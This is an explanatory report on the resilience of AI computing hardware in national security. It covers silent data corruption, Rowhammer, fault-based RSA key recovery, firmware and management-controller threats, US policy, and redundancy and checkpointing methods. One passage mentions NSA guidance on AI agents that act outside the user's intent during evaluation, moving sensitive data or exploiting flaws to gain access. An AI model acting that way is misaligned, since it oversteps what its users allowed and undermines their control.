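# Resilience of computing hardware and why it matters for AI in national security

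## What hardware resilience is, and the parts of an AI computer

Hardware resilience is the ability of computing equipment to keep working correctly, or to fail visibly and recover, under faults, attack or loss of supply. For artificial intelligence (AI), that equipment includes the chips that train and run a model and the memory, cables, power supplies and cooling systems around them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI that runs mostly on commercial chips, so a weakness in ordinary computing equipment can become a military weakness.

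Hardware resilience covers three properties. Fault tolerance means working correctly even when a part has gone wrong. Tamper resistance means making it hard for an opponent to alter a machine, or read what is inside it, without leaving a trace. Supply-chain robustness means being able to keep getting parts and to rely on them. The National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024), a workshop record, reports that Bob Wisnieff of IBM distinguished threats to the supply chain itself from threats that come through it. A factory fire is an example of the first, and a doctored chip in a genuine box is an example of the second.

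### Faults, errors and failures

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) defined "fault", "error" and "failure", which people mix up in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a radiation particle striking a memory cell. An error is the part of the machine's internal state that is wrong as a result. A failure happens when the error makes the machine deliver incorrect service to the user. Many errors never cause a failure, because the machine overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

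The smallest error is a bit flip, in which a stored or computed 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse, by accident or attack. Its effect depends on which bit flips. For example, in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, a change that would hardly affect a model. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the top bit of the exponent gives roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

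Hardware faults can be transient, intermittent or permanent. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a physical cause for each: particle strikes cause transient faults, rising electrical resistance causes faults that come and go, and electromigration (current slowly displacing the metal of a wire) causes permanent damage. The kind of error that worries operators most is silent data corruption, a wrong result that the hardware produces without reporting any error. The paper gives the example of a chip that adds 1 and 1 and returns 3.

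Meta (2025), in an account of how it keeps its AI hardware reliable, puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, against one per million for the random bit flips that engineers had earlier brought under control. Meta gives no time span, so the figure indicates scale more than a rate. Manufacturing is part of the explanation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, a 2025 paper from Google by Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, reports that defective chips slip past factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow, across every type of data-centre compute chip. Design bugs and temporary faults also cause silent corruption, according to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data.

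### Chance and choice

Reliability deals with accidental faults and security with faults an opponent chooses, so the same weakness can carry very different risks. Suppose that one in every million bits of a stored model would ruin the model's answers if flipped. A random flip then does serious harm one time in a million, which an operator might reasonably accept, but an opponent who can choose which bit to flip does serious harm every time.

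Backups have the same problem. If two computers each fail on one day in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both fail on only one day in ten thousand. That calculation no longer holds if they share a power line or if an attacker targets both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several parts that were meant to back each other up.

Yet the two fields often study the same defect. The standard example is Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of cells. It works because the cells in dense memory chips are close enough to disturb one another electrically. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016), in *RowHammer*, tested 129 memory modules from 2008 to 2014 and found the effect in 110 of them. Few normal programs would trigger the flaw, so it could look minor as a reliability problem. But it breaks memory protection,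 because a program could change another program's data just by accessing its own. Mutlu (2019), in the retrospective *RowHammer*, recounts how Google's Project Zero team showed in 2015 that an ordinary user's program could use the flips to take over the core of the operating system.

A chance fault can also reveal a secret. RSA digital signatures rely on two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. Many servers save time by calculating a signature once with p and once with q, then combining the two halves. If a fault corrupts only the q half, the finished signature s is still correct with respect to p. Anyone who knows s, the signed value m and the public exponent e can then calculate sᵉ − m, which is divisible by p but not by q. The greatest common divisor of that number and N is p, which is enough to work out the private key.

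Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues (2022), in *Open to a fault*, searched for such accidents in billions of signatures from tens of millions of machines. They recovered several private keys, one of them associated with a top-ten website. Few machines were affected, and the flaw exposed only software without a protective check, but the exposure had lasted for years. Ryan, He and colleagues, in *Passive SSH key compromise via lattices*, later did the same for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers. Researchers had believed that a passive listener could not see enough of an SSH connection to recover keys this way.

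### One request through the machine

*Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the sort of machine that might answer an analyst's question to a language model. It is a rack in which 72 graphics processors work as one, with one host processor for every two of them. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces such a request through vLLM, a program for serving language models.

Before the analyst types anything, the server copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, from storage into working memory. If storage stops working, the model cannot load. If storage returns a damaged or altered file, every later answer comes from a model with the wrong weights.

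The host processor (CPU) receives the question, splits it into tokens (short pieces of text, each with a number), and places it in a queue. It then copies the data to the accelerator. If the host fails, expensive chips sit idle. It can also keep running with a fault and corrupt data before any AI runs. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, recounts a case from Facebook in which a computation sometimes gave valid files a size of zero. The software could not unpack those files, and entries went missing from the output database.

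The accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, does most of the computation. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU). To answer a question, the accelerator first processes all the question's tokens together, then produces the answer one token at a time. If it halts, the request fails. A miscalculation can add a wrong token to the text that the accelerator uses to compute later tokens.

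The processor's memory sits beside it. The largest data-centre chips use HBM, which is stacks of memory dies close to the processor, while workstation and some server cards use GDDR, which is separate chips on the circuit board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* lists both within one family, a GPU with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and a sister design with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7. An outright memory failure usually ends the job. It is worse for memory to return a wrong weight because, as Gordic explains, the chip has to load the weights again for each new token. At NVIDIA's stated peak of 22 terabytes a second, a Rubin GPU could read its entire HBM about 76 times a second, so a single flipped bit can enter dozens of calculations a second until something repairs it.

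Error-correcting code (ECC) catches much of this by storing extra bits that let memory repair small errors and detect some larger ones. Newer chips are not necessarily better. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) found that memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on NVIDIA's H100 as on the older A100, although other critical parts of the H100 had improved.

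The network joins accelerators into one machine, using short links inside each rack and Ethernet or similar links between racks. A broken link can leave the other accelerators waiting. A corrupted message gives healthy chips wrong numbers, and if different chips receive different versions of the message, their results no longer match.

Almost all of these parts contain firmware, low-level software stored in a device that starts and controls it. Faulty firmware may stop the device from starting. Malicious firmware can report that nothing is wrong, and the software above it has little means of detecting the deception. Checks therefore start from a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct. Two protections build on it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to protect data and code even from the machine's operator. Attestation is a signed statement by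 hardware about what it is and what software it runs, which a distant party can check. NVIDIA's rack offers both, and compares firmware and drivers with reference values that NVIDIA supplies, so a customer who accepts the result is also relying on NVIDIA.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer inside a server that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* notes that the BMC runs independently of the main operating system and can change start-up settings and install firmware. Without a working BMC, staff may have to repair the server in person. An opponent who controls the BMC can control every layer above it, including the operating system, and report false temperature and health readings.

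The remaining parts are power and cooling. During large training runs, power demand can rise and fall by megawatts as thousands of GPUs work in step, and racks of this class are water-cooled. If either power or cooling fails, the rest of the system stops. If voltage or temperature drifts, the chips may keep running but calculate wrongly. Meta reports that these silent faults depend on both.

Training a model uses the same parts for weeks, so the mean time between failures, the average running time from one failure to the next, is very important. If 10,000 parts each average five years between failures, one of them will fail about every 4.4 hours on average. Operators therefore save checkpoints, copies of a training run's state from which it can restart. Silent corruption makes checkpoints less effective. Meta describes one pattern in which a fault produces a value that is "not a number",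 which spreads from one accelerator through the cluster and halts it. In another, the wrong values look plausible, and the run seems to progress for weeks although the model isn't improving. By then, the recent checkpoints may also be wrong.

### Stopped, wrong or leaked

All this damage affects the user in one of three ways. The system stops (a loss of availability), gives wrong answers (a loss of integrity), or reveals information it should have kept secret (a loss of confidentiality). Avižienis and colleagues say deliberate attacks have the same three goals: to halt a service, modify it improperly, or access confidential information.

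Three invented illustrations, none of them a recorded event, show what each could mean in service:

- Availability: an air-defence unit uses a model to sort radar tracks, and the server shuts down during a raid. The crew knows at once and goes back to sorting by hand, more slowly.
- Integrity: an intelligence agency uses a model to search satellite images for missile launchers. A faulty chip makes it miss some of them, and the analysts read the empty result as good news.
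- Confidentiality: another customer of a shared data centre recovers fragments of an agency's questions from memory. The answers were all correct, but the questions show which sites the agency is watching.

Designers can give up some availability to protect integrity by making a machine halt whenever it detects an error. An analyst with a day to spare would normally want that, but the air-defence crew might prefer a doubtful track with a warning beside it to a blank screen. Which machine counts as "more resilient" therefore depends on the task.

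### Who can cause the fault

Both what an opponent can do and what evidence researchers can collect depend largely on access to the machine. The cases below are ordered from no opponent to opponents with increasingly deep access. The last two fit this order less well, because a supplier acts before the machine exists and an attacker with weapons does not need access to its inner workings.

1. No opponent. Wear, heat, radiation and factory defects cause the faults. Operators' failure records show how often they occur, and fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose in simulation or in real hardware, shows what they do to a model.
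2. An ordinary user of the machine. This person rents time on it or runs a program there, with no special rights. Rowhammer belongs here.
3. Someone who controls its firmware. Such an opponent works beneath the operating system, often through the management controller, and may remain after the owner has reinstalled everything else.
4. Someone who can touch it. A technician, a thief or the staff of a hosting company could tap wires, disturb the voltage or swap parts. The tools can be crude: Avižienis and colleagues mention heating memory with a hairdryer until its errors break the software's security.
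5. A supplier. A manufacturer or dealer could pass off worn parts as new, withhold deliveries, or insert a hardware trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. Specialists disagree about where to put the effort. At the National Academies workshop Mike Lyden of Draper Laboratory judged cyberattacks that disrupt operations more probable than sophisticated trojans, and Wayne Austad of Idaho National Laboratory wanted systems that can withstand untrusted parts in preference to securing every link of the chain.
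6. Someone with weapons. A missile, a drone or a saboteur at a substation can destroy the building or cut off its power. Error-correcting memory and attestation are no help against that, and a backup server in the next room fails along with the first.

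## Why governments treat AI hardware as a security matter

The main American order on AI in defence and intelligence is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and applies to the Department of War (the name current presidential documents use for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster, but Trump also promises that AI tools will be available "when they matter most". Keeping that promise depends on the hardware that runs them.

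### What NSPM-11 requires

One stated aim of the memorandum is a supply chain that an enemy cannot sever during a conflict. This aim appears in the statement of purpose, which gives no agency a task, and the public text contains no order to stockpile chips, pay for a second factory or buy a set share of equipment at home. The closest provision is an instruction to revise procurement so that agencies can quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors, since Trump blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". However, those vendors may still depend on the same supply chain. If an agency buys models from three companies and all the models run on one chipmaker's accelerators, a halt in that chipmaker's deliveries is a common-cause failure that affects all three.

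The memorandum's strongest rule requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. The memorandum makes an exception for changes that the government knows about and approves, but this may apply only to modification. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), extends the exception to disabling and degrading.

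The rule covers what others are able to do, whatever they intend, so it has large consequences for hardware. A company that can push new firmware to a server's management controller may well be able to degrade the whole system. Anyone who can trigger a remote disabling feature in a chip would be able to do the same. A contract can forbid a company to use that power, but it cannot bind a foreign intelligence service, so the "other means" used against adversaries have to be technical or physical. Nobody could fully comply with the rule if it were taken literally, because no contract clause removes an enemy's ability to hit a data centre, as strikes in the Gulf have shown.

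The dispute that preceded the rule was about software. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in February and March 2026. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Breaking Defense connects the memorandum to that dispute and reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-making, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for which the memorandum allows a waiver. The memorandum's wording covers both a vendor that refuses service and a chip with a hidden switch, though the drafters were probably thinking more about the vendor.

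Trump also ordered a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power. It should include new AI computing sites with "appropriate high security requirements" and a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. A separate order requires agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, partly to improve the physical and cyber security of data centres. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the purpose is to protect the most advanced models and the data centres behind them from foreign adversaries.

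Two more orders call for baseline security practices and for standard methods of testing and verifying AI systems. The White House memorandum defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems across the "AI technology stack", which includes chips, servers, accelerators, storage, cloud services and networking. A baseline that covered only models and their software would therefore fall short of the order.

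Another definition, that of "AI incident response", covers accidental faults. It includes "intentional or unintentional performance degradation" and lists technical malfunctions alongside attacks. An accelerator that miscalculates because of a factory defect would count, even with no opponent involved. Oddly, none of the orders in the public text uses the term.

| Task under NSPM-11 | Who leads | Due in 2026 |
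|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for computing, including secure sites and a test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director | 3 September |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director | 3 September |
| Partnerships to secure advanced AI and data centres | The secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director | 3 October |
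| Joint strategy and baseline security practices | The secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director | 3 October |
| Standard test and verification methods | The secretary of war, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October |

As of early December 2026, none of the documents in this table appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that agencies missed their deadlines, because White House officials review the strategy and the test methods before publication, and the test methods may be partly classified. A classified annex was also due on 3 September, and it could have been finished without the public knowing.

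The closest published guidance is a set of ten practices that NSA (2026) and other agencies released on 20 October. The practices are for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside the user's intent while developers are evaluating them, such as by moving sensitive data or exploiting a flaw to gain access. The announcement does not link the guidance to NSPM-11 and contains nothing about faulty or altered hardware.

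### The order, the act and the second memorandum

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It mainly addresses how advanced AI changes what attackers and defenders can do to software. It gives officials 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them and distributes patches. It also sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing programme.

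The order does not mention chips or servers. It could still help with one hardware problem, flawed firmware, because firmware is software. A flaw in a management controller's firmware would be a natural case for the clearinghouse, but a worn memory chip or a counterfeit part would not.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must address risks including counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and insiders. The Pentagon must then add the resulting practices to its rules for companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI. It must give priority to the most capable systems, and the strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security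 systems, the government's term for its most sensitive military and intelligence computers.

How much of a contractor's hardware the framework covers is open to argument. Congress defines the covered technology as an AI system and "all associated components", but every example it lists is code, data, model weights or a description of methods. The framework probably has to include hardware, because physical standards and a duty to address counterfeit parts would make little sense without it. A contractor could still cite the list of examples to argue for a narrower reading.

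The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy for securing AI and until 31 August 2026 to report on threats and security measures. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists counterfeit parts among the risks the policy must address, alongside data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and unauthorized access.

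Section 1513 has no such deadline for its framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that Congress asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026. The firm compares the framework with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's security scheme for contractors, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to finish. If the new framework takes as long, several generations of accelerators could enter service before the rules for them exist.

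On 12 June 2026 Trump signed a second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of national security systems. It has no rule specific to AI hardware, but its general rules cover AI machines that belong to such systems. The Committee on National Security Systems sets baseline requirements, which must be at least as protective as federal civilian standards unless the committee decides otherwise. The NSA director can issue emergency directives about a threatened system, even if a contractor operates it for an agency.

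NSPM-12 also requires a report that covers cloud services for classified work at civilian agencies and recommends secure settings. The report's drafters must coordinate with the people preparing the computing roadmap. An agency that rents accelerators from a cloud company can't inspect or repair them as an owner could, so its protection comes largely from the settings it chooses and the evidence the provider supplies.

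### Reasons given outside the United States

The United Arab Emirates has written minimum requirements for AI security that extend beyond defence. The government's policy, *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, covers infrastructure, governance, algorithm protection, operational safety, threat monitoring and performance evaluation. The government's stated reason is that AI has become part of critical functions and decision-making in many industries. This is close to the American argument from dependence, but without the emphasis on war.

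In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. The concern resembles the one behind the control rule in NSPM-11, but NVIDIA answers to a rival government, so a contract gives China much less assurance. China therefore has a reason to replace foreign chips in state facilities even if nobody has found a backdoor in one.

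### The argument in four premises

None of these documents sets out the whole case for treating hardware as a security matter, but one can put it together from their requirements and the engineering evidence:

1. Military and intelligence missions depend on AI.
2. The hardware that runs AI can make errors that nobody sees.
3. An opponent can cause such errors on purpose.
4. An opponent or a crisis can cut the supply of hardware.

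If all four are true, a hardware failure could damage a mission, and a government has a reason to require machines that resist failure or reveal it.

The first premise is easy to overstate. The NSA uses Claude Mythos, but this doesn't show that the agency depends on advanced AI. When the machine stops, an office that can return to its old method within an hour loses some time, while one that has dismissed the people who knew that method loses the capability altogether. Dependence therefore tends to grow with adoption, which NSPM-11 is intended to accelerate.

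The second of the four has the best support, mostly from companies that run large numbers of chips. At Meta's rough figure of one silent fault per thousand devices, a cluster of 10,000 would have about ten affected devices. These might not change any military decision, since many errors never reach the user and an analyst may notice that an answer makes no sense.

Security officials and reliability engineers disagree about the third premise. Rowhammer shows that a program can flip bits in memory on purpose, so the premise is true in at least some conditions. It is much harder to say how often an opponent could get a program onto the right machine, hit the right bits and gain enough to justify the effort. Congress considered the possibility serious enough to require protection against tampering and counterfeit parts, without having to establish that such attacks are common.

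The fourth problem, an interrupted supply, can occur even when chips are free of tampering and defects, for example if they are stuck in a port. It calls for different remedies, such as spare parts and a choice of manufacturers, which can conflict with the remedies for tampering. Using more suppliers helps a buyer withstand a blockade but can increase the risk of receiving doctored chips.

### The case against giving hardware priority

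Even if all four premises are true, they justify spending more on hardware only if the money would prevent more harm there than elsewhere, and critics have good grounds to doubt that it would.

An attacker will usually take the cheapest route that works. Suppose, for illustration, that stealing an administrator's password costs $10,000, planting malicious firmware costs $1 million, and either would expose the same files. If a defence raises the cost of the firmware attack to $10 million, the attacker can still get the files for $10,000. The NSA's recent advice fits this pattern. The agency named unpatched systems, default configurations and weak monitoring as the weaknesses to fix, according to *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (Jamison, 2026). In October the NSA joined the FBI in an advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government who target sensitive data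 (NSA, 2026). The techniques indexed with the advisory include cross-site scripting, which exploits a common flaw in websites. An insider with a valid login may need even less skill than an attacker using that technique.

AI may also be making software attacks easier. In Executive Order 14409, the White House ordered a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. If AI reduces the effort needed for software attacks faster than for hardware attacks, the case for fixing software first gets stronger.

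This reply has limits. The cheap routes do not always give an attacker the same access as the expensive ones. A stolen password might open an office network but not an isolated classified system, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the software above it. Password security and hardware security also partly overlap, because an attacker with an administrator's password may be able to log in to the management controller and alter the firmware from there. Once a defender has closed the cheap routes, only the expensive ones remain, and the invented attacker above would turn to firmware as soon as a password cost more than $1 million. The reply also does not apply to accidental faults, which occur whether or not an attacker has a cheaper way in.

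The other objection is that testing each batch of chips, tracing every part and certifying every supplier takes time, during which an agency may be working with older equipment or none. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* places NSPM-11 within a wider effort to speed up American AI and roll back Biden-era oversight. Congress, in section 1513, requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefit of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI. A hardware rule that adds a year to every purchase would have trouble passing that test unless its supporters could say how much harm it prevents.

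NSPM-11 ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with the concern that a rapid revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The letter was about weapons policy, but hardware testing involves a similar trade-off between speed and thoroughness, because some defects appear only after long running under load and a shortened test would miss them.

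A reasonable compromise is to set rules according to each system's mission, which is roughly what Congress meant by requirements in proportion to risk. A system that drafts travel orders can run on ordinary commercial servers with standard precautions. One that identifies missile launchers warrants repeating calculations on different machines, controlling its parts more closely and practising how to work without it. Many systems fall between these two, and choosing sensible rules for them requires quantitative estimates.

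### Duties without measurements

Official documents establish that the president wants a supply chain that survives a conflict, that the Pentagon has to address counterfeit parts, and who is responsible for each task. They provide very little evidence of the size of the risk. To estimate it, an agency would need to know at least how often hardware fails or is attacked, how often this affects a mission, and how much damage follows. None of the three presidential instruments or section 1513 gives a figure for any of these.

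The same documents call for work that may supply some of the missing numbers. The section 1512 report is one possible source, although the description in the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article from August 2026, suggests that it is more a review of practices, gaps and available products than a count of failures. NSPM-12 could produce better data. In it, the White House requires new thresholds for reporting incidents on national security systems, and agencies may have until about 9 December 2026 to adopt them. If the thresholds cover unexplained wrong results as well as intrusions, the government will begin to learn how often its own machines fail. Otherwise, the statistics will leave out chips that miscalculate without any sign of a fault.

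## How computers are designed to survive faults

Almost all protection against hardware faults is some form of redundancy, meaning extra bits, calculations or whole machines that would be unnecessary if nothing ever went wrong. Each method also depends on an assumption about the faults, usually that they are rare and unrelated. This assumption is fair for faults caused by cosmic rays and tolerable for those caused by ageing chips, but it does not hold for faults that an opponent causes deliberately.

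### Repairing memory with extra bits

The simplest protection for stored data is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s in a word even. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd, which shows that the word contains an error but not which bit flipped.

Bell Laboratories built two relay computers for the US Army's Aberdeen proving ground, and two or three of their 8,900 relays failed each day. The machines detected these failures and so gave no wrong answers, but their calculations often stopped on unattended nights and weekends. Richard Hamming, who worked at Bell Laboratories, therefore described a code in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) that also locates the wrong bit, so the machine can correct it and continue.

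An extended Hamming code stores the four data bits 1011 in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and puts check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Check A makes the number of 1s even across positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Check B does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check C for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. An eighth bit makes the number of 1s even across all eight bits.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
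| Role | check A | check B | data | check C | data | data | data | overall parity |
| Stored bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the processor reads the word, a decoder repeats the checks. It adds 1 if check A fails, 2 if B fails and 4 if C fails, and the total gives the position of a single wrong bit. Suppose bit 5 flips, so that 01100110 becomes 01101110. Checks A and C fail, so the total is 1 + 4 = 5, and the decoder flips bit 5 back.

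If bits 5 and 6 both flip, checks A and B fail and the total is 3, which wrongly points to bit 3. The eighth bit keeps the decoder from flipping that bit. A single flip would have made the overall count of 1s odd, but two flips leave it even, so the decoder reports an error it cannot correct.

The code fails when three bits flip. If bits 3, 5 and 7 flip, only check A fails and the overall count is odd, exactly as if bit 1 alone had flipped. The decoder therefore flips bit 1 and accepts the wrong data, 0110. At most, the machine logs a routine correction.

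If each bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between two reads, three bits in the same eight-bit word will flip about once in 18 quadrillion reads. The code relies on that independence, which doesn't hold when a single fault damages several neighbouring cells at once.

Half the bits in this small word are overhead, but the share is smaller for longer words. By Hamming's rule, 64 data bits need seven check bits and an overall parity bit, or 12.5% more storage. According to *Robust AI*, error correction uses 12–25% more memory bandwidth.

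Accelerator memory follows the same pattern. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper on recovering training runs, explains that the error-correcting codes in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) correct single-bit errors. When two bits flip in one protected block (32 bytes in recent HBM), the hardware reports the error and the driver stops using the surrounding region of memory. The program usually crashes, although the GPU may still be usable. Error-correcting codes also don't protect against a processor that reads the right numbers but adds them incorrectly.

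### Why large machines fail often

Doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures if the chips fail independently. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a job on 16,000 chips is interrupted about every 3.1 hours. In ordinary training, one failed chip stops the whole job because every step combines results from all the groups of chips.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues checked this rule against 11 months of Meta's records in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). They found that it held well for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, and projected that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. However, the rule gives a long-run average. A few bad machines caused a burst of network failures in Meta's clusters in the summer of 2024, and an operator who can find and remove such machines will have fewer failures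 than the average implies.

### How often to save

A training run that fails every three hours has to restart from a checkpoint, and its operator must decide how often to save one. Saving often takes time away from training, while saving rarely means repeating more work after each failure. John Young published a formula for the best interval in 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues derive it in a few lines in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

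Let S be the time that a save holds up training, M the mean time between failures, T the interval between saves and R the time needed to restart. Between one failure and the next, the job makes M/T saves. A failure falls on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work. The time lost per failure is therefore:

lost time = (M/T) × S + T/2 + R

As T grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Setting the derivative, −MS/T² + 1/2, equal to zero gives the best interval:

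T = √(2 × S × M)

For the 16,000-chip job, M is 187.5 minutes. If a save takes two minutes, the best interval is √750, or about 27 minutes. The job then spends nearly 14 minutes per failure on saving and the same on repeating work, for a total of 15% of its time. A ten-minute restart would add about five percentage points.

At the best interval, the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is √(2S/M), so saving four times as fast halves the loss:

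| Time to save | Best interval | Time lost before restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 27 minutes | 15% |
| 30 seconds | 14 minutes | 7% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4% |

*GoCkpt* (2025) identifies the overhead of each save and reload of training progress, more than the interval between saves, as the bottleneck. One remedy is to copy most of the data in the background. A full save may take minutes, but Saxena and colleagues count only the part that holds up training, which is typically a few seconds.

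Large projects use the formula. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how the developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, used the same reasoning to choose a 48-minute interval between saves. That interval would suit, for example, a system that takes two minutes to save and fails two or three times a day.

Real failures don't always fit the formula's assumption that they are equally likely at any moment. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training project on 504 GPUs that at one stage saved its progress every 2.2 hours. Interruptions set training back 0.98 hours on average, close to the half interval that the formula assumes. But operators stopped some runs just after a save and lost only minutes, while some unexpected failures set training back two to three hours.

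The calculation also assumes that errors are detected immediately. Saxena and colleagues show that if detection takes longer than the calculated interval, the best interval becomes slightly longer than the detection delay. They also advise keeping more than one old checkpoint, since the newest may already contain the error. Saving checkpoints faster helps little when silent corruption goes unnoticed for weeks, and the money is better spent on detecting the error sooner.

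### Spare machines and faster restarts

Spare hardware can replace components that have failed permanently. According to NASA, some early space computers, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's experimental STAR, kept spare processors and memories switched off until the computer detected a permanent fault. These cold spares use no power but take time to start up. AI clusters often keep spares running and tested, which makes replacement faster but leaves expensive accelerators idle.

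Even a prepared spare needs time to take over. Kim and colleagues measured an 88-second recovery on 64 A100 GPUs, using in-memory checkpoints and partly prepared spares. Setting up and loading the checkpoint took 35 seconds, and repeating lost work took 53. If a failure occurred every 14 minutes, recoveries of that length would take up about a tenth of the machine's time.

Many failures can be fixed without spare hardware. Kim and colleagues cite a ByteDance study in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of a 256-GPU system in which it fixed 73%. These rates differ so much that an operator should measure the rate on its own cluster before deciding how many spares to buy. Kim and colleagues' system, Leto, keeps the model's current state in memory that survives a program crash and has a second program ready on the same GPU. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times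 faster than the best checkpointing systems they tested. If the hardware itself is broken, Leto must recover from an ordinary checkpoint.

In the largest systems, restarting can take longer than the time between failures. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) projects that a 600,000-GPU system would fail every five minutes and could need more than an hour to restart. No checkpoint interval would make restarting workable for such a job, so it would have to keep running through failures.

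The usual way to keep training going when chips fail is to give the same work to several groups of chips, but r copies require r times the computation. SPARe assigns each portion of the training data to several groups, which work through their portions in different orders and stop as soon as every portion has been processed once. If a group fails, another already has the same portion later in its queue. Lee and colleagues calculate that this needs only two to three times the normal computation, even with 20 copies assigned. In simulation, it cut training time by 40–50% compared with full replication. The extra computation is still substantial, so SPARe only makes sense where restarts would otherwise take up most of the schedule.

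### Computing twice, or three times

Copies can also expose wrong answers. If two computers do the same calculation and disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, a voting circuit can take the majority answer.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how much this helps. Let p be the probability that one computer works for the whole mission. If failures are independent and the voting circuit is perfect, the trio works when all three survive or exactly two do:

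p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If each copy has a 99% chance of working, triplication cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.03%. If each has a 90% chance, it cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%. Below 50%, triplication raises the chance of failure, because at least two of the three copies are more likely than not to fail.

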